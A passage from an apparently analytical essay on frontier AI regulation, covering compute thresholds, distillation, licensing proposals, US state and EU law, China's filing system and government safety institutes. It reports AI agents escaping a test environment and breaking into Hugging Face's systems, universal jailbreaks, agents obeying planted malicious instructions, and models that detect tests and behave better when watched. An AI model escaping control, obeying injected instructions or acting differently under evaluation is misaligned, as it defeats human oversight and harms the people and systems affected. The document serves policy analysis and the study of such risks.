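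Revenue is no better as a sign of danger. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about \$3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. Such a company could train a very powerful model and still not count as "large" under California or New York law. The revenue test does protect small firms from the heavier duties, and a company with \$500 million in sales can afford a compliance department. But California's legislature acknowledged, in a finding reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

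A legislature could also regulate the developer as a whole, so that a company with one large model would have to follow the rules for all its models. In 2025, Ball, the critic of thresholds, and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for a similar approach, triggered by a company's spending on AI research.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SB 53 requires incident reports only for models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and public information does not show whether the internal model mainly responsible was above that threshold. The Institute for Law & AI therefore recommended that frontier developers report incidents involving any of their foundation models, including those still in training. It also expected models trained with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to surpass the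 present frontier soon.

Of the alternatives, this one works best for regulating established companies, because they could no longer avoid a duty by pointing to the size of one model. But it still requires a rule for which companies qualify, and the Institute's proposal covers only those that have trained at least one model using more than $10^{26}$ operations. A newcomer that has trained only small models would not be covered.

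### A small model with a large teacher

Distillation is the most direct way to keep a capable model under a compute threshold. A developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a large "teacher" model, and the student gains much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes how this might get around the European threshold.

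Suppose a teacher model took $2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP to train and uses 500 billion weights for each token. Suppose also that a student model with 20 billion weights comes close to the teacher on dangerous tasks after training from scratch on 15 trillion tokens, which takes $1.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, less than a hundredth as much. Whether a law covers the student can depend on how much of its training text the teacher generated, since generating each trillion tokens takes about $10^{24}$ FLOP.

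| | Teacher writes 1 trillion tokens | Teacher writes 10 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training plus the teacher's writing | $2.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP | $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP |
| Cost at \$2 per chip-hour | \$3.9 million | \$16 million |
| Over the EU line? | No | Yes |
| Over the line in SB 53? | No | No |
| Covered by RAISE as first passed? | No | Yes, if the cost of the teacher's writing counts and the same company trained the teacher |

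The European result in the second column depends on the recital about synthetic data. That recital would be hard to apply if the student's developer had bought the answers from another company, because the developer wouldn't know how many weights the teacher used. In the first column, the Commission could still act on the student's abilities, as Fenwick points out. But the Act defines "high impact capabilities" as those that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models, and a student that is nearly as good as its teacher may not meet that definition. The Commission would then have to rely on its power to designate models with an equivalent impact, after first finding out that the student existed.

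California's count includes later changes to a model, but this student is a new model, and SB 53 has no explicit rule for distillation, according to a comparison on JD Supra. In New York, an early bill published by the State Senate treated any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model, however small. The version that passed covered a student only if the compute for it cost more than \$5 million and its developer had already spent over \$100 million training frontier models. The amended Act defines a frontier model by the $10^{26}$ count alone, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's summary.

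A distillation clause is hard to write well. New York's first version covered training a smaller model on a larger one's output to give it similar capabilities. Much of the text on the internet now comes from AI models, so almost every new model trains on some of their output. The requirement of similar capabilities keeps the clause from covering all of these models, but to apply it, somebody has to test both models and decide how similar they must be.

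Goertzel and Pitt's objection is therefore much weaker against reporting rules, but it still mostly holds against bans. A developer can work out before training whether a run will pass $10^{26}$ operations, and a court could check the answer against chip records. But compute is a poor guide to whether the finished model is dangerous, so an official who wants to forbid one model and allow another still has to examine what each can do. That is easier than what the workshops attempted, because a tester can find out whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen, or breaks into a computer without being told to, and doesn't have to decide whether the model is generally intelligent.

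## Licensing: what was proposed and what became law

Since 2023, legislators have had to choose whether a developer that crosses a compute threshold only has to fill in a form or has to stop and wait for a government's permission. They have mostly used licences, registration, disclosure, audits and liability.

### One developer under five rules

Suppose a company plans to start the example run of $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP on 1 March, finish it in late July and release the model on 1 October.

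| Instrument | Training, 1 March | Release, 1 October | If the model later causes harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Waits for approval, if the law covers training | Waits for approval, if the law covers release | The authority can withdraw the licence |
| Registration | Starts once the company has filed the details | Goes ahead | The authority knows whom to question |
| Disclosure | Goes ahead | Goes ahead, with a published account of risks and tests | The company has to report the incident |
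| Audit | Goes ahead | Usually goes ahead; an outsider checks the company's work | The auditor's records may show what the company neglected |
| Liability | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Victims or the state can sue |

Suppose that in May a half-trained version proves very good at breaking into computers. A licensing authority could block the model's release until the company had shown that it could prevent misuse. If officials did nothing, the model would stay off the market under licensing, but under the other instruments it would be released on 1 October, provided that the company had filed the right papers and told the truth in them.

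Liability takes the least work to run, because no official has to judge anything in advance. It fails when the damage exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing \$50 billion of damage, and the company has assets of \$10 billion. The expected damage is \$500 million, but the company's expected loss is only \$100 million, because it cannot lose more than it has. A \$200 million precaution that removes the risk would therefore be well worth the money to everyone else but not to the company. Requiring insurance would help if an insurer could price the risk.

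### The proposals of 2023

Licensing reached the US Congress in May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. At a Senate hearing, Lindsey Graham, a Republican, compared AI with nuclear power, where a commission must license anyone who wants to build a reactor. He asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether AI tools should need licences too, and Altman agreed, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. Graham wanted an agency that could also revoke licences. Christina Montgomery of IBM did not want a new agency and preferred to regulate particular uses of AI, but when Graham pressed her, she conceded that some tools might need a licence.

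Altman's written evidence was less definite. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a capability threshold. The difference matters because registration would have let OpenAI continue without waiting for approval. He did not say where the threshold should be or what an applicant would have to prove, beyond meeting safety requirements that included internal and external testing.

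In September 2023 Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a one-page framework for a law, which is reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, as *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). They proposed licensing companies rather than individual training runs or releases. An independent body would oversee any company that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing data and reporting incidents, and the body could audit applicants. The heading uses the term "licensing regime", but the text below it states only that companies should "register", without specifying whether they would have to wait for a decision. CSET observed that somebody would have to define the key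 elements before the government could license AI firms properly.

The most careful proposal was *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), written by 24 researchers, some of whom worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. It considers licensing either the company or the activity, at the training stage or the release stage. To get a licence to release a model, a developer would have to show that it had met a set of safety standards, as in drug approval. A licence to train a model could require the developer to protect it from theft, keep a register of incidents and assess the risks before each new training run.

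They had two main reasons for covering training. Someone can steal a model before its release, and companies use their models internally, or have contractors test them, well before releasing them. American law already works this way in a few fields. An experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone flies it, and most people who hold certain dangerous germs and toxins have to register, pass security checks and admit inspectors.

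Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to develop standards and hire people who understood the technology before any licensing, which they thought would be too heavy a burden given the risks of the models then available. They left open which agency would do the work. Sara Hooker, who criticised compute thresholds a year later, is one of the 24 listed authors, although according to the paper, a listed author need not endorse all of it.

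### Incumbents, open models and missing standards

Altman's enthusiasm made some people suspicious, since a licence that OpenAI could easily obtain might keep its competitors out. Licensing is tolerable for competition if it covers only very large runs, but ruinous if it extends to everyone who fine-tunes a model. If an application costs \$10 million in testing, staff and legal fees, it adds about 1.4 per cent to the \$700 million cost of the example run, and about 7 per cent to a \$140 million run of $10^{26}$ operations. A start-up that spends \$1,000 adapting somebody else's model couldn't afford it.

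Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees, is harder to prevent because the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that make them. Anderljung and colleagues suggested the usual remedies: a waiting period before officials may join the industry, rotation between posts, independent experts, and representation of a wide range of interests. Blumenthal and Hawley also wanted strict conflict-of-interest rules. These remedies work moderately well elsewhere, but they do not address a subtler form of capture, in which safety standards are modeled on the leading companies' practices and a newcomer with a different and perhaps safer design has trouble meeting them.

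Open-weight models raise a different objection. A licence assumes that somebody stays responsible for the licensed thing and can withdraw it, but nobody can recall published weights. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. An authority that licensed the publication of weights could not undo a mistaken approval, so it would probably refuse in doubtful cases, and researchers and small firms would lose access to the best models they can inspect and alter. A supporter of licensing can answer that irreversible steps are the ones that most need checking beforehand. Anderljung and colleagues suggest restricting the transfer of a doubtful model's weights during a monitoring period of perhaps twelve months. A compromise based on this suggestion would be for the developer to offer the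 model through its own servers during that period and publish the weights afterwards if no problems had emerged.

The most serious objection to licensing is that nobody knows what an applicant should have to prove. The legal scholar Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, contrasts AI with medicines, where companies and regulators share an established science of what to test for and how to analyse a clinical trial. Tests of AI models are largely improvised and change with each generation of models. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, likewise found that drug-style approval fits frontier AI poorly, because the product is hard to define, the harms are deeply uncertain and many parties are involved in making and using a model. They still expected better tests and experience with milder rules to remove some of these difficulties.

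This objection has less force against a modest licence. An inspector can check whether a company protects its model weights, has named someone who can halt a training run, and has done the tests it promised, without predicting what the model will be able to do. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) similarly recommends that regulation in general start with broad principles under close supervision and move to specific rules as knowledge improves. Such a licence would stop a careless company from starting, which is more than any disclosure law does, but it would not certify that a model is safe.

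### What the American states enacted

California came closest to controlling releases. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to write a safety protocol before training, protect the model from theft and keep the ability to shut it down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or \$500 million of damage from an attack on infrastructure. This was not a licence, because developers would have judged the risk themselves and needed nobody's permission. But the attorney general could have sued, even before any harm occurred if a violation put the public in imminent danger. OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to its author, state senator Scott Wiener, arguing that the federal government should make such rules.

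Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his veto message, he objected that it selected models by cost and size, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, and that this could give the public "a false sense of security". He added that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. Hooker had made much the same point, and it is a fair one. Yet a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of $10^{26}$ operations but differs mainly in requiring less of companies.

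SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is a disclosure law. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over \$1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also publish a test report with each new frontier model. It must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It must also regularly send that office summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The law protects employees who report dangers. Fines reach \$1 million per violation.

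The company that found its half-trained model breaking into computers could therefore release it in California after describing what it had found and how it had responded. But SB 53 also makes it illegal for a company to depart from its own published framework. If the framework promised not to release such a model without certain safeguards, the attorney general could enforce that promise, though a company can avoid this liability by promising little.

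New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, prohibited the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The 2026 amendments removed that prohibition. The amended act requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours. Illinois then added a requirement for annual outside audits, starting in 2028, with SB 315. Auditors can discover that a company skipped a test or tampered with a result, which readers of a published report cannot. But auditors whom companies choose and pay have a reason to be lenient, as the history of financial auditing shows.

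Two California bills proposed rules for those who audit or certify AI. As first drafted in 2025, AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and would let the public report their misconduct. SB 813, in its first version, would have the attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers, who would gain a defence in court if someone sued them over harm from a certified model. That defence gives companies a reason to seek certification, but it also weakens liability in cases where a lenient certifier has approved an unsafe model.

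To address this problem, Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed what they call a regulatory market. The government sets an outcome, for instance that a model must not make it easier to produce a biological weapon than existing tools do. Private regulators compete to turn that outcome into technical requirements, and every developer has to choose a regulator. The government licenses the regulators and keeps checking that their methods achieve the outcome. The scheme moves the difficult judgement to people who may be better paid and quicker than civil servants, but an official still has to decide whether a private regulator's tests for biological weapons are any good.

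### Registration as groundwork

In July 2023 Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national register of the largest AI models. Hadfield argues that a state cannot regulate what it cannot see, whether land, companies, cars or pesticides, and that a few secretive firms hold most of the knowledge about frontier models. A developer that wanted to deploy a model larger than GPT-4 would disclose to the government the model's compute and number of weights, the nature and sources of its training data, the tests performed on it, and what the developer knew of its abilities and risks. The information would stay confidential, and the developer would not have to meet any standard.

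Such a register could become a licensing system with little new administration, because business customers would have to check that a model was registered before buying access to it, as employers check that a worker may legally work. Hadfield calls the result an "off-switch". If one developer reported a dangerous ability that others had not yet tested for, officials could suspend registrations, and businesses could no longer buy access to the suspended models. Later legislation could turn registration into a licence by making it conditional on a security inspection or a test result. By then the registry's staff would have seen many models and would know better what to ask.

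The off-switch would not always work. Hadfield's scheme applies to models that a developer wants to deploy, so the company in the example could train its model and use it internally for months before the government learned of it. Customers who had already downloaded a model's weights could ignore a suspension. Hadfield thought this mattered little so far because open-weight models were considerably smaller than GPT-4. By training compute, that stopped being true in 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1, the largest version of which took nearly twice the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. Once hospitals and banks depend on a model, officials will also hesitate to switch it off for all of them at once.

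According to Hadfield, the United States had no AI-specific registration requirement as of 2025. New York has since created one through the RAISE Act. WXXI News reported that developers had to begin registering with the state in November 2026, ahead of the act's other duties. It is too early to say what officials will learn from it.

### Europe: release first, withdrawal later

The European Union's duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Providers of models with systemic risk have to assess and reduce the risks and test the models, including by attacking them as a hostile user would. They also have to report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A voluntary code of practice describes these duties in more detail. Companies that signed its safety chapter send the Commission a report on a new model by the time they release it, but they don't have to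 wait for a reply before the release.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through appointed experts, and require the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. It can also fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with an annual turnover of \$20 billion could be fined up to \$600 million, a little less than the cost of renting chips for the example run.

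The Commission can order a model withdrawn, much as a licensing body could revoke a licence. No American state has a comparable power. Because developers don't have to wait for approval before release, the power's value depends on how quickly the Commission can recognise a dangerous model. Withdrawal works well for a model that runs on its maker's servers, but the order would come too late for one whose weights are already on a million computers.

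### Prior approval in China

Under its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, China requires a company to complete a security assessment and a filing with the authorities before it launches a public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The company tests its own model and submits the results. The provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, reviews them and tries out the service, and the national office makes the final decision. Officials call the process a filing and not a permit, but a company that launches without completing it breaks the rules. Baidu and several other companies opened their chatbots to the public on 31 August 2023, after the regulator had cleared them. By the end of March 2025, the regulator had registered 346 services.

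A technical document from February 2024 sets out unusually concrete tests. It lists 31 risks, covering offences against "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of individual rights and unreliable answers in sensitive fields. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a separate set it ought to answer. The second limit stops companies from passing with a chatbot that declines to discuss anything political.

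These tests fit a censor's needs, because a censor wants forbidden answers to be rare. They would be poor protection against someone who needs just one. If a model wrongly answers 5 per cent of forbidden questions, and we treat each attempt as independent, a person who rephrases the same request 50 times will get at least one answer with probability

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92.$$

The document mentions deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons as longer-term dangers to watch, but sets no pass mark for them. The rules also exempt research and development that isn't offered to the Chinese public, so a laboratory can train a model of any size, use it internally or sell it abroad without going through the filing.

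The Chinese system is some evidence against the view that prior approval is unworkable. Officials examine hundreds of services against written criteria, and China's AI industry has stayed within months of the American leaders. The licence covers only the opening of a chatbot to the public, so the system gives no evidence about whether officials could judge a training run. It does show that a government with a strong enough motive can make AI companies seek approval for their services before releasing them.

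### Pre-emption and the bills of late 2026

Congress has spent more effort on limiting state laws than on replacing them. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) reports that supporters of pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, fear a patchwork of conflicting rules, while critics fear that a weak national law would cancel stronger local ones. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and that a later attempt at pre-emption through the annual defence act also failed. An executive order of December 2025 told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws it considered onerous.

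In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a compromise in a 269-page discussion draft. It would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. It would also require the largest developers to publish safety plans and, every six months, give independent auditors full access to their records, staff and systems. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that penalties could reach \$1 million per violation per day. A Commerce Department office would certify the auditors, so the draft included a form of licensing for auditors but not for developers.

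The draft's authors then split it into separate bills. The safety part, the FRONTIER Act, went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July. Saxena (2026) noted in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" under the original plan, in the words of Trahan's office.

After the break-in at Hugging Face, the companies voiced more support for safety rules. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on 9 September, Reuters reported. On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. These commitments resemble the requirements of the state laws, but they are voluntary and no court can enforce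 them.

The elections of November 2026 gave Democrats both houses of Congress from January, and pre-emption has become harder to win support for. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws weaker than itself, and may go ahead without Obernolte. She would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to build new ones with little human involvement. On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a SAFE AI Act that likewise leaves states free to go further. It includes civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

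Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. A developer of very large models would fall under it if its yearly AI revenue exceeded \$500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeded \$1 billion. Because of the budget test, the bill would reach even a well-funded start-up with no products. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that there was a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than \$1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident the leading laboratories have disclosed has caused harm on this scale. A judge could act before any harm occurred, but the government would have to assemble its proof while the model was in use or about to be.

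On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further than that draft. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he proposed mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, and independent tests after which the government could block a model it considered unsafe.

Pramila Jayapal's plan is the only one with a full licence. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a system that she modelled on the oversight of national banks. An AI company worth \$1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and a smaller one would need a charter from a new federal authority. Both would have to renew their charters every ten years. High-risk systems would also need approval before release. The plan doesn't define an "AI company", so it leaves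 the old problem of definition unsolved, and requiring a vote in Congress on each large company would invite heavy lobbying.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Would a developer need approval? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | In committee; Trahan is revising it | No; outside reviewers check its work |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline | None announced; the government could stop a model in an emergency |
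| Anthropic's draft | Private draft | No; a judge could halt a model |
| Amodei's outline | Blog post | The government could block a model after testing |
| National AI Charter Act | Framework, not introduced | Yes, for the company and for each high-risk system |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | In committee | Training above $10^{25}$ operations would stop until a federal review process existed |

The last of these, which Landes describes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, could lead to the licensing of training, depending on what the review process required.

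### Why nobody licenses training

No jurisdiction is known to require government approval before a frontier training run begins. Early objections to licensing included that developers could hide their work and that the technology to be licensed was hard to define. Both problems have proved manageable in the case of the largest developers. SB 53 and the EU AI Act already identify those companies well enough to impose duties and fines on them, and a licensing law could cover the same companies.

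A licensing authority could not yet reliably separate safe models from unsafe ones. But it could run a more modest licence with conditions on security, testing and the ability to stop, using inspectors like those who already visit laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Neither the US federal government nor California has tried even this, so practical difficulty cannot fully explain the absence of licensing.

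Much of the rest is political choice. Newsom rejected a compute threshold when it triggered a prohibition, but later accepted one that triggered reports. New York dropped its prohibition and kept the paperwork requirements. Altman, who had asked for licences in 2023, told another Senate committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval to release powerful AI would be "disastrous" for the American lead, *The Washington Post* reported. His reason was competition with China, a version of the rivalry premise. McGinnis had used rivalry mainly to argue against bans and treaties, but the fear of falling behind has also kept the United States from licensing its own companies, even though China requires approval of its chatbots.

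The July 2026 break-in began in an internal test, before any decision to release the model mainly responsible. This suggests that licensing only releases would miss a growing part of the danger. China's filing, Hadfield's register and Jayapal's approval of releases would all come after internal testing. Of the American proposals, Amodei's assessments before training and internal use come closest to covering that stage, but they do not by themselves require the company to wait for approval.

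## Whether governments can judge advanced AI: the safety institutes

To block unsafe models, a government needs officials who can tell what a model can do, and it must care enough to employ them. McGinnis doubted that officials would know enough, and thought they might be unable even to offer a prize for safe AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy doubted that governments would take enough interest, since mainstream academics saw no serious threat. Since 2023 several governments have founded safety institutes, which test advanced models and study their risks but usually have no power to forbid a model.

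### From ChatGPT to "super intelligence"

Academic opinion changed within a decade. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern neural-network research, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Later that year the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something about as bad, at 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. People who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. Many researchers still think the fear is misplaced, but it is no longer a fringe view in the field.

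The British government set up an AI taskforce with £100 million in April 2023. In November it hosted 28 countries and the European Union at a summit at Bletchley Park. The delegates, including those of the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". That week Britain turned its taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced an institute of its own.

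Goertzel and Pitt defined an "AGI Sputnik moment" as an achievement that makes the prospect of useful human-level AGI in the short to medium term "broadly evident to the public and policy makers". The claim that regulation would have to wait for such a moment comes from Sotala and Yampolskiy's summary of their paper. Goertzel and Pitt themselves wrote about bans, which they thought very unlikely both before and after the moment. They expected that once everyone could see AGI's value, some countries would press ahead without waiting for a treaty. The one exception they allowed was that if progress stalled soon after the moment, diplomats might have time to build something like the nuclear treaties.

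ChatGPT fits their definition only in part. It made AI impossible to ignore, but in 2023 most politicians treated it as a powerful new product, not a sign that machines would soon match people at everything. Governments also didn't need it to start regulating AI in general. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021, though the Act's special duties for the most capable models entered the negotiations only in 2023.

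The comparison with Sputnik is also less encouraging than it sounds, because a shock that gets a government's attention may lead it to develop the technology faster. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States founded NASA within a year to catch up. The treaty that bans nuclear weapons in orbit came ten years after the launch.

In February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Three days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and gave more weight to crime and national security. In June the Trump administration also dropped "safety" from the name of the American institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI.

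In early August 2026, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). It did not disclose the document, the measures or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*), and CBS News reported in September that the text had still not been released (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The Federation of American Scientists argued in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the United States should not have to accept AI's most consequential outputs on faith in institutions.

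President Trump then gathered the leading companies for a voluntary accord and put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. He also ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The change of name is weak evidence of what officials expect, but it suggests they are aware of the idea of AGI. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California sued OpenAI in November and that the state's attorney general counted the break-in at Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control.

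If there has been a Sputnik moment, the summer of 2026 fits the description better than November 2022. Goertzel and Pitt have so far been right that no ban would follow. The complaint that governments would pay no attention no longer holds, although they have mostly made requests of companies rather than given them orders.

### Three testing bodies

| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISSI) | EU AI Office |
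|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | About £66 million a year; over 100 technical staff in 2025 | \$10 million a year | Over 125 staff in 2025, only some of whom work on model safety |
| Legal basis | Part of the science ministry, with no statute of its own | Part of the Commerce Department's standards agency | The EU AI Act |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Can demand it |
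| Power over release | None | None | None before release; the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model afterwards |

Britain made up for its lack of knowledge by hiring experts. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind. The institute has advertised technical posts at up to £145,000 a year, which is high for a civil servant but modest by AI company standards. McGinnis had wanted panels of computer scientists to choose which safety research to fund, but he did not foresee that the same kind of people might work for the state as testers.

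The American centre shows how easily a government can lose such knowledge. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to new models before and after release. But its budget is about an eighth of the British institute's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, a November 2026 Associated Press investigation carried by La Nación. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

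By then the government had renamed the centre again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). Critics fear that political appointees will soften findings the industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. Both could happen. In October the centre and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for dealing with agents that escape their operators' control during training or testing.

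The EU AI Office has the strongest legal position, since it can require a developer to give it access to a model, including the source code. But much of its staff works on research policy, industry's adoption of AI and other parts of the AI Act. In 2025 it sought outside contractors, for about €9 million, to help it test for dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Its enforcement powers date only from August 2026, so it is too early to say whether it can use them well.

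An international network of such bodies first met in San Francisco in November 2024 and has ten members, including Japan, Singapore, Canada and Kenya. They run the same tests on the same models and compare results. An early exercise with Meta's Llama 3.1 showed that small differences in method could change the results, which is useful to know before setting a pass mark in law. In December 2025 the members removed "safety" from the network's name too.

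### What the tests found

The British institute's best-known test is a simulated attack on the computer network of an invented company. An AI agent has to complete 32 steps in sequence to take over the network, and the testers record how far it gets. In a March 2026 paper, the institute's researchers compared seven models, each limited to 10 million tokens per attempt. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. Raising the limit to 100 million tokens improved the results by up to 59 per cent, so a tester who set the lower limit would have underestimated the models.

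In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May a newer version finished in 6 of 10. Ten attempts each are too few to measure the improvement well. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would get six or more of the nine successes by chance about 18 per cent of the time. But even a 30 per cent success rate would give an attacker an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. The simulated network lacked active defenders, so the results are stronger evidence about poorly guarded companies than about well-guarded ones.

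Safeguards have improved under the same scrutiny. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 describes a search for universal jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a model to answer almost any forbidden question in some field. The institute's experts found one in every system they tested. For questions about biological weapons, they needed about ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. The added time greatly improves protection against casual misuse but does much less to stop a determined expert.

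The American centre's fullest public evaluation, from September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 sets of tests. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on it were on average twelve times as likely as the American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work. The commerce secretary used the results to advertise American AI, which is a reason to read them warily. But because DeepSeek publishes its weights, the centre could run the tests without anyone's permission, and other laboratories can repeat them.

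In October 2026 the company Scale AI published a chemistry test, developed with the centre, made up of questions with both harmless and harmful uses. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, it has 600 questions, and Scale tried them on about 30 models. The models were right about half the time, and the best about 67 per cent of the time. Models usually answered even when they had classed a question as potentially dangerous. The developers keep the questions secret so that future models cannot be trained on them. A good score does not prove that a model would help a novice in a real laboratory, where much can go wrong that no written answer covers.

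Government scientists can therefore measure what McGinnis assumed officials would not understand. His other complaint, that nobody could define a finished, friendly AI, has held up better. Tests can show that a model is dangerous much more easily than they can show that it is safe. A model that takes over the simulated network has that ability, but one that fails might have succeeded with more tokens or better instructions. No institute has announced how many successes in ten attempts it would consider too many.

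### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave better when it can detect that it is being tested. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues measured this ability using 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would identify the test 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing.

Suppose that a model does something seriously harmful in a fraction $p$ of its real tasks, but recognises a share $a$ of tests and behaves well in those. The probability that testers see the harm at least once in $n$ runs is

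$$1-\bigl(1-p(1-a)\bigr)^n.$$

If the harm occurs once in 1,000 tasks and the model never detects a test, 1,000 runs have a 63 per cent chance of revealing it. If the model detects 80 per cent of tests, the chance falls to 18 per cent. A company with a million customer tasks a day would see about 1,000 cases in that time. Testers who get a model a week or two before release cannot do enough extra runs to close that gap, at least when each run takes hours.

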